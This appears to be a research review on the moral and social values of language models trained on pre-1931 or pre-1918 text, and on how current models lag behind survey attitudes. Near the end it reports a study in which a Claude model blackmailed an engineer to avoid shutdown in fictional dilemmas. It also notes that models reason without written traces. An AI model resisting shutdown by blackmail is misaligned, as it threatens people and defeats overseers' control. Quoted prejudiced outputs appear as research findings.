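Vintage models avoid the influence of modern pretraining, apart from the later text that slips in through misdated documents.

Among models trained on historical text, the largest with published details is talkie, from Levine and colleagues. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931. TypewriterLM, from Luo and colleagues, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913.

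Both teams tested their models mainly on knowledge, language and reasoning. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture of its sources and can produce offensive text. Luo and colleagues give a similar warning and say their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". These warnings are reasonable, but they don't show how often either model expresses an old moral view.

Luo and colleagues also describe Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could use a family like this to study values by asking each model the same moral questions and checking whether the answers change with the cutoff. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of this kind.

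### Counting prejudice in Polish text

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) measured one aspect of values. Kocur trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, at a total cost of about $104.

Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of antisemitic writing at the time. The largest model imitated a demographic report and invented its figures, with 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and only 82,000 Jews in the whole province a few lines away. These examples show that the models can produce such text, but not how often they would produce it when the prompt doesn't name the subject.

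Kocur took prompts from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group and had the largest model continue them. Of the 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged 3 to be prejudiced.

If that sample is typical, about 1.2% of continuations from neutral prompts are prejudiced. This estimate is based on only 3 cases, so the true figure could be between about 0.4% and 3%. Kocur did not apply the screen to a modern Polish model, so the result doesn't show how much of this prejudice comes from the age of the text.

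Five language models scored 301 continuations by the same written standard, but the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest, so using them as judges did not solve the problem of the small sample. Anyone who measures old values with an AI judge should therefore check its labels against human readers' labels before comparing models.

### Twelve moral questions for talkie

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to surveying a vintage model's values. It compares talkie with GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions, eight based on old Gallup polls and four on the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972.

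The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, which the model completed with a one-word verdict followed by a reason. For example, a 1936 question about whether married women should earn money became a sentence about a wife who takes a paid job although her husband earns enough for both, ending with the word "is". For each question, the researchers drew 25 random answers and one answer made of the most likely words, and in most cases used the most common verdict.

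The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's answers described the death penalty for murder as justifiable, and spanking a child as well, although its answers on spanking were divided. It described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences would disturb the harmony of the marriage, which is as much a prediction as a moral judgement.

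The figure of ten out of twelve overstates how much the models differ in general, because Yakura and colleagues wanted contested questions that would interest present-day participants. From each subject area of the General Social Survey, they first picked the question on which public opinion had changed most. The models would probably have agreed more on a random set of moral questions that included some about theft or kindness.

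In 94 of 300 initial attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a side, so the researchers required it to give either a positive or a negative verdict. This forced choice may account for some of the contrast.

Yakura and colleagues then compared talkie's verdicts with the earliest Gallup results. The verdicts matched the majority on five of the eight questions. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time, so this is hardly evidence that talkie reproduces public opinion. It doesn't show the opposite either, because the polls date from 1936 to 1969 and opinion may have changed after talkie's cutoff. One of the mismatches was on abortion, where the poll question was about a specific case and the sentence was general.

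The study's main experiment measured how talking to these models affected people's views of the past. Half of the 240 participants talked to talkie and half to GPT-5.5, and all tried to predict their model's answers to four of the questions. Before and after, they rated how much people 100 years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

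Participants thus changed their opinion of real people based on a model whose answers match the polls little better than chance. Many had asked talkie about race, women's rights and homosexuality, where they could expect old views to differ from their own. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that these subjects may have driven the change.

### The missing comparison with a modern twin

GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, ability and post-training as well as in the age of its training text. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", which is a better comparison because it has the same architecture as talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation. Its text came from FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

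The twin did better on average than the historical model in tests of knowledge, language and numeracy, though leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. No published study seems to have given both models the same survey of values. Yakura and colleagues suggest using the twin as a closer comparison in future work.

Underwood and colleagues tested both models on their Chronologic benchmark. In one version of the test, a model assigns probabilities to an authentic answer and several wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows how often each model gave an authentic answer the highest probability.

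| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing for a given context | Facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

Training on old text clearly raised the probability the model gave to authentic answers. But much of this effect may come from style, because the twin can give a wrong answer a higher probability simply because it sounds modern. The benchmark measures how well an answer fits its period, and agreement with that period's moral views is at most one part of that fit.

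A survey of both models could use probabilities in a similar way. After an unfinished sentence such as "For a married woman to take a paid job is", one would calculate

*s* = ln P("right") − ln P("wrong")

for each model. Suppose talkie gives "right" a probability of 2% and "wrong" 4%, while the twin gives them 6% and 1%. The scores are then −0.69 and 1.79, a difference of 2.48 towards disapproval in talkie. These figures are invented.

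One model might use the word "wrong" more often than another on every subject. To allow for this, the survey should include acts that people judged much the same in both periods, such as theft, and subtract the average difference between the models on those questions. It should also phrase each question in several ways, because small changes in wording can greatly affect the answers. Yakura and colleagues first tried "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", but talkie completed it as if it meant childbirth, so they had to add "deliberately".

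Even the twin differs from talkie in more than the period of its training text. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The two corpora also cover different subjects, so a difference in values could come partly from the mix of sources, such as more sermons and fewer discussion forums in the older one.

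A survey of talkie would also not directly show how old text affects most developers' models, because talkie's training text is all old, while an ordinary corpus mixes old and new. Measuring that effect would require training otherwise identical models with different shares of old text and giving them all the same survey.

### How much old text does it take?

Experiments suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning can have a large effect on how a model writes. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) chose 250 passages from 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany. Others described non-European places and went on to generalise about race.

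They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the question-passage pairs, at a total cost of $29.50. They then tested it on the remaining questions and repeated the process until they had used all 250 questions for testing. Three expert readers judged whether the answers were plausible for a writer in 1914.

| Model | Judged plausible |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% |
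| GPT-4o | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% |

The test questions were not in the training data, so about 200 old passages changed the model's answers on other subjects too. But "plausible" covered facts, style and attitude together, and the experiment did not measure whether the model's moral views had changed in ordinary conversation. Fine-tuning also gives a model one kind of text at the end of its training. The same passages scattered through a pretraining corpus of billions of documents would probably have far less effect.

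In a later test from Chronologic, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text raised its score for resembling human historical prose from 11.9 to 88.4 out of 100. Its score for writing suited to a given context rose from 44.0 to 53.8, but its score for filling in missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9. A model may therefore imitate the style of 1910 well and still be a poor guide to what people wrote then.

### Modern influence in post-training

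Turning a vintage model into a chatbot requires examples of conversations, and almost all available examples are modern.

Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie further on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They acknowledge that this feedback inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this process, a smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

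Nobody seems to have measured whether the feedback also changed talkie's moral views. On Chronologic's probability test, talkie's score for writing in context fell only slightly, from 24.9% before post-training to 23.8% after. This suggests much of the period character survived, although a judge that gave harsh opinions lower scores could still have softened them.

This matters for interpreting the answers to the twelve moral questions, because the description of the experiment calls the deployed talkie instruction-tuned in one place and says it has no instruction tuning in another. If the answers came from the chatbot, Claude may have influenced some of them. Asking both versions the same questions would settle the matter.

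Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Every word of an example answer had to come from the historical passage it was based on, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. The team then trained its own historical model to write questions and kept 287,860 question-and-answer pairs.

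This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but modern taste can still affect which answers the model learns from. A language model ranked the candidates for quality, and it could have ranked passages higher when their opinions are acceptable today. Luo and colleagues also point out that later social values would be hard to detect if they had leaked into the model, because someone would have to prompt for them and judge the responses.

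### Modern models imitating the past

Asking a modern model to answer as someone from 1914 would be much cheaper than training one on historical text, but in 2025 it worked badly. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave GPT-4o up to 20 examples of period prose to imitate, and a classifier still placed most of its writing in the twenty-first century. In up to 20% of answers, some modern models also broke character with remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known".

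Fine-tuning helped, but expert readers could often tell model answers from the real passage. Shown the real passage with three model answers and asked to pick the real one, they chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. By chance, they would have picked each option 25% of the time.

Models have improved since then. In the other version of Chronologic, models write their own answers, and a judge compares them with authentic passages and weaker alternatives. These are some scores for writing suited to a given context, on a scale where authentic passages average 90:

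| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 |
| talkie, chat version | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 |

A modern model can now write more convincing historical answers than talkie, a much smaller and less capable model. But its imitations tend to exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people would not have, and women can be implausibly pious. Someone relying on such answers could therefore overestimate how sexist or religious people were in 1880. Earlier models fell back on modern writing, so their answers could have led to underestimates.

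The details of the context matter too. Attaching the wrong historical setting to each question lowered GPT-5.4's score from 68.0 to 54.3. One question is about how important the colonial official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. In 1882 a government commission credited Macaulay with introducing it, but in 1922 an Indian nationalist wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves. Asking for "the Victorian view" hides such disagreements.

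Human readers are also an unreliable standard for period attitudes. In the plausibility test, pairs of experts agreed 79% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.55. The experts found the task hard and often had to do research. One difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric an answer had to be to seem plausible for 1914.

### Whose views reached print

Even a perfect model of old text would not represent the people who lived at the time. Publishers printed work by people who could write and had access to a publisher, and libraries later chose what to keep and scan. Underwood and colleagues expanded Chronologic with books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in Bombay and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that published writing still mostly reflects elite experience.

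The vintage corpora are narrower. TypewriterLM was trained almost entirely on Harvard Library's books. One digital library in Kraków supplied nearly four fifths of Kocur's corpus, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. A prejudice common in Kraków's newspapers could therefore seem typical of all Polish speakers.

Changes in who gets published can also look like changes in attitude. In BookPAGE, male authors outnumber female ones, but the gap narrows in later decades. If women write more often about women in senior jobs, the number of female chief executives in the books would rise even if no author's views had changed. Comparing male and female authors separately within each decade would test this, just as comparing deeds and newspapers separately tests for a change in sources.

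Surveys can show how far text and public attitudes differ, but only for years when pollsters asked the relevant questions. Gallup's polls began in 1935, too late for talkie's period. For more recent decades, *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) compares the answers of simulated film characters from 1990 to 2019 with those that real Americans gave to the World Values Survey in the same years. One of the three questions is whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Researchers could run the same check on models trained on text from the 1990s before relying on similar models for 1930.

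## How far present-day models lag behind current attitudes

Unlike vintage models, the models most people use learned from both old and new text. Tests for outdated attitudes in these models can measure three different things. For example, the World Values Survey, an international survey repeated every few years, asks people whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. A researcher could put that question to a model in three ways.

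| What the test measures | What the model has to answer |
|---|---|
| Its picture of a society | What share of Americans agreed with this in 2017? |
| The opinion it gives as its own | Do you agree with this? |
| The judgement it applies in a task | Which of these two equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman, should get the job? |

A model could estimate the American figure correctly, reject the statement when asked for its opinion, and still favour the man when choosing between applicants. The three survey studies below mainly measure how models describe society's attitudes. No published study seems to have used attitudes that changed over a known period to test whether models apply outdated ones in tasks.

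### The implicit anchor

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*) had four models predict how adults in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, national pride, abortion and homosexuality. They compared the predictions with real answers from three or four survey rounds, or *waves*, per country, between about 1999 and 2023.

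The researchers turned each set of answers into a point on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, equality and participation. To put different questions on the same scale, they calculated

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

where *x* is the average answer in one country, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across all the survey's respondents. For example, people rated whether homosexuality is justifiable from 1 to 10, with a mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.21. A predicted average of 5.2 therefore gives a *z* of 0.50. A country's position on each axis is the average of its *z* scores, with signs reversed where necessary so that higher always means more secular or more self-expressive.

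The *implicit anchor* is the survey year that a model's answers most resemble when the prompt names no year. Daryani and colleagues found it in four steps:

1. Ask the model how adults in a country would answer, without giving a year.
2. Place the predicted answers on the map.
3. Measure the distance from that point to the country's real position in each wave.
4. Take the year of the nearest wave as the anchor, and subtract it from the year of the latest wave to get the lag.

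This example uses the years of the American surveys but invented positions. The model's prediction is at (0.12, 0.30).

| Survey year | Real position | Distance from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | (0.00, 0.10) | 0.23 |
| 2006 | (0.05, 0.16) | 0.16 |
| 2011 | (0.10, 0.25) | 0.05 |
| 2017 | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.13 |

The anchor is 2011, so the lag is six years. These are the real results for the 36 countries whose position changed measurably:

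| Model | Average lag | Median lag | Countries where the latest wave was nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 5.5 years | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 0 years | 58% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 0 years | 56% |

For Gemini and Qwen, the average comes from a minority of countries with long lags.

These lags probably overstate how outdated the models are, because a lag can't be negative. Suppose 30% of a country's people held some view in 2006, 36% in 2012 and 42% in 2018. A prediction of 38% is four points too low and closest to the 2012 figure, so it counts as a lag of six years, while a prediction of 46%, which is four points too high, counts as no lag. Over many countries, such errors cancel out in the average prediction but not in the average lag.

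Chance alone can produce a long lag. Picking one of each country's survey waves at random would give an average lag of roughly eight years and would select the latest wave 30% of the time. Claude's average lag has a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 9.3 years, which includes the average for random picks. Gemini and Qwen did better than chance.

The models do better when measured by average distance. All four were closest on average to the latest wave, though for Claude the difference was tiny (0.180 from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before). The models also placed countries fairly accurately. Each model's average distance from the latest survey positions was between 0.15 and 0.24, while the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. The largest errors were for Thailand, South Korea and Japan.

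### Asking about a particular year

Putting the year in the prompt did not remove the lag. When Daryani and colleagues added the year of each country's latest survey, the average error changed by less than 0.01 for every model. They point out that a large effect was unlikely, since a prompt with no year already suggests the present.

The models also misjudged change over longer periods. In ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, attitudes had moved steadily in one direction. When the prompts named each survey year, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of that change. In four countries where attitudes had hardly changed, the models predicted more change than the surveys recorded.

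To test whether the models' predictions captured when attitudes had changed, the researchers compared each predicted change between survey waves with the actual change over the same years. They then shuffled the order of the predicted changes and repeated the comparison. If a model's predictions captured only the general direction of change, they should match about as well after shuffling. Gemini was the only model whose predictions matched better in the correct order in every version of the test.

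Reversals were the hardest changes for the models to reproduce. Values had moved one way and then turned back in six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), which gave 24 cases across four models. A model succeeded if its path turned by at least 120° at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Models succeeded in only four cases: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned sharply in the right year but covered only 19% of the real distance.

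### Two predictions for the same question

A map position combines many questions, so changes on individual questions can cancel out. *ChronoCulture* avoids this by comparing answers to one question at a time. Each of its 10,360 pairs, drawn from 72 countries, gives the real answers to one question in an earlier and a later year between 1985 and 2022. In France, for example, 46.5% agreed or strongly agreed in 2010 that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. In 2020, 17.4% did.

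The benchmark measures such shifts with the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far answers move along the scale. For a question with *K* equally spaced options, it is

*W* = Σ |F_old(*j*) − F_new(*j*)| / (*K* − 1)

where F(*j*) is the share of people who chose option *j* or an earlier one, and the sum runs over every option except the last. The distance is 0 if the answers are the same in both years and 1 if everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other. In Bangladesh, for example, the survey asked whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country.

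| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | | | |

*W* is (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313) / 3 = 0.25, a very large shift. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have missed the shift.

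The researchers had six models predict the answers for each year, after leaving out the quarter of question-country combinations where each model's knowledge was weakest. The results therefore probably make the models look better than they are. In 80% to 87% of the pairs where attitudes had shifted, both predictions were closer to the real answers from the same year.

| Position of the two predictions | Share of shifted pairs |
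|---|---|
| Both closer to the older answers | 38–42% |
| Both closer to the newer answers | 41–45% |
| Each closer to its own year | 9–15% |
| Each closer to the other year | 4–6% |

The models' predictions are divided almost evenly between those closer to the older answers and those closer to the newer ones, so their main problem is predicting too little change rather than being stuck in the past. On abortion in Canada, for instance, Llama 3.3 gave similar predictions for 1999 and 2022, although opinion had changed markedly. Where attitudes had changed most, the models usually got the direction right, but the typical predicted shift was only 26% to 40% as large as the real one, even after excluding pairs with identical predictions.

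When the prompt gave no year, the newest survey was the closest match in 46% to 48% of cases. Many questions have several older surveys and only one newest, which lowers the share expected by chance. For Llama, the newest year was the closest match 55% of the time when there were two years, compared with 50% by chance, and 36% of the time when there were three or more, compared with 31% by chance. Naming the year helped noticeably only when the prompt asked about the older year and attitudes had since changed a lot.

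Models' accuracy varied by subject and region. For large shifts, both predictions were reasonably accurate in 40% of pairs about family and 17% of pairs about democracy and political engagement. On World Values Survey questions, the figure was 35% for Western countries, 16% for South and Southeast Asia, and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. Outdated norms of family life in Western countries are therefore one of the easier cases for developers.

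### Closest to the latest survey

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compared models' answers to 75 questions with the last three waves of the World Values Survey and found that they matched the latest wave most closely.

For this result, Liu and colleagues kept a country only if the model matched its answers from the latest wave about as well as the worldwide average did. This favors the latest wave, because some countries will qualify through a lucky match that doesn't extend to earlier waves. Three of the eight models matched too few countries to be included.

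It is also unclear whether the test measured the model's own opinions. Liu and colleagues describe the answers that way, but the prompt asked for a distribution based on "how humans may respond" and named no country. A model that followed this instruction was predicting what people in general would say. Liu and colleagues also assume that models should reflect contemporary opinion, which *ProgressGym* disputes.

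Although the three studies' conclusions seem hard to reconcile, their results all fit a model that has one fairly recent but imprecise picture of each country's attitudes. Averaged over countries, that picture is closest to the latest survey. In any one country, a small error can make an earlier survey the closest match. Since the model has much the same picture for every year, it gives similar predictions for 1999 and 2022.

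### Old text, recent feedback and old surveys

Old text in the training data is the most obvious explanation for a lag. Suppose an attitude changes steadily, so that its level in year *t* is *a* + *bt*, and a model averages text from different years, with a share *wᵢ* from year *tᵢ*. Its prediction is then

Σ *wᵢ* (*a* + *btᵢ*) = *a* + *b* · (average year of the text).

A model that averaged the attitudes in its training text would lag behind current attitudes by the average age of the relevant text. A few books from the 1950s, mixed with mostly recent text, would be enough to produce a five-year lag. Averaging would also smooth out reversals in attitudes.

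But old text alone can't explain the models' positions. Most countries in the map study moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that averaged old and new text should be behind the latest survey on both axes. On the secular axis, three of the four models were slightly behind, by about 0.05, while Qwen was ahead by 0.07. On the self-expression axis, Claude, GPT and Qwen were ahead of the latest survey by 0.04 to 0.12, and Gemini was level with it.

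Human feedback is a better explanation for the self-expression results. Liu and colleagues suggest that models resemble recent opinion partly because present-day people judge their answers in post-training. If those people are also more tolerant than the average citizen, their judgements could push a model's predictions beyond the attitudes recorded in the latest survey. Liu and colleagues also suggest that mobile internet and social media have made recent text more plentiful, which would pull models towards recent opinion in pretraining. None of the three studies compared a model before and after post-training, so they can't separate these two causes.

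The surveys are getting old too. The latest American wave dates from 2017 and the German one from 2018. A lag of zero means only that a model resembles the most recent survey, so a model that described the United States accurately as of 2026 would probably get the same score as one that described it as of 2017. Models that seem too far towards self-expression may be right about the present if attitudes have kept moving in that direction. If a country's attitudes have instead moved back since its last survey, an up-to-date model could look outdated.

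The next wave of the World Values Survey, which had not been released when *ChronoCulture* appeared in October 2026, will help to show whether models are ahead of the old surveys because they reflect more recent attitudes. Researchers could save current models' predictions now and compare them with the new answers later. If the models do reflect more recent attitudes, their predictions should match the new answers better than the old ones.

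### Whether post-training removes older values or covers them

Post-training could teach a model to give modern answers without removing what it learned from old text. The model might then reject an old norm in conversation but still apply it in an unfamiliar task. No published experiment seems to test this for dated social attitudes. The closest evidence is about how AI models themselves behave.

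In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a Claude model on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%.

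Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour on separate audits. Training on examples in which the assistant advises *users* facing ethical dilemmas worked just as well on the test with far less text, and also did better on an audit. A model can therefore score well on familiar questions and still behave badly elsewhere, but broader training can reduce that problem.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Two findings support this. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if its training applied mainly to the character called Claude. In one experiment, training on fiction about well-behaved AI and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.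 Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Other work at Anthropic also suggests that text from earlier in training continues to affect models. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on just before it. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

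These results make it plausible that post-training hides some older attitudes without removing them. A chatbot might say that women have an equal right to jobs but describe men and women differently when it drafts references for them. However, the Anthropic experiments used documents written for the purpose, which may have much stronger effects than old books scattered through a huge corpus. Pretraining data also includes a great deal of modern text, so the default attitudes of a model that falls back on it may not be old.

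Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether old attitudes remain. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is developing methods to inspect a model's internal activity directly, but the update doesn't describe a test for dated social attitudes.

A more direct experiment would reuse the pair of models proposed for testing data cleaning, one trained on the full corpus and one without the flagged passages. Researchers would give both models the same post-training, and before and after it they would test each model's picture of society, its stated opinions and its judgements in tasks. The versions that can't yet follow instructions would need suitable prompts. If removing the passages changed the answers before post-training but not afterwards, post-training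 alone would have been enough for the situations tested. If, after post-training, the model trained on the full corpus gave modern opinions but still favoured men when choosing between equally qualified applicants, and the other model showed no such preference, removing the passages would have prevented a bias that post-training didn't correct.
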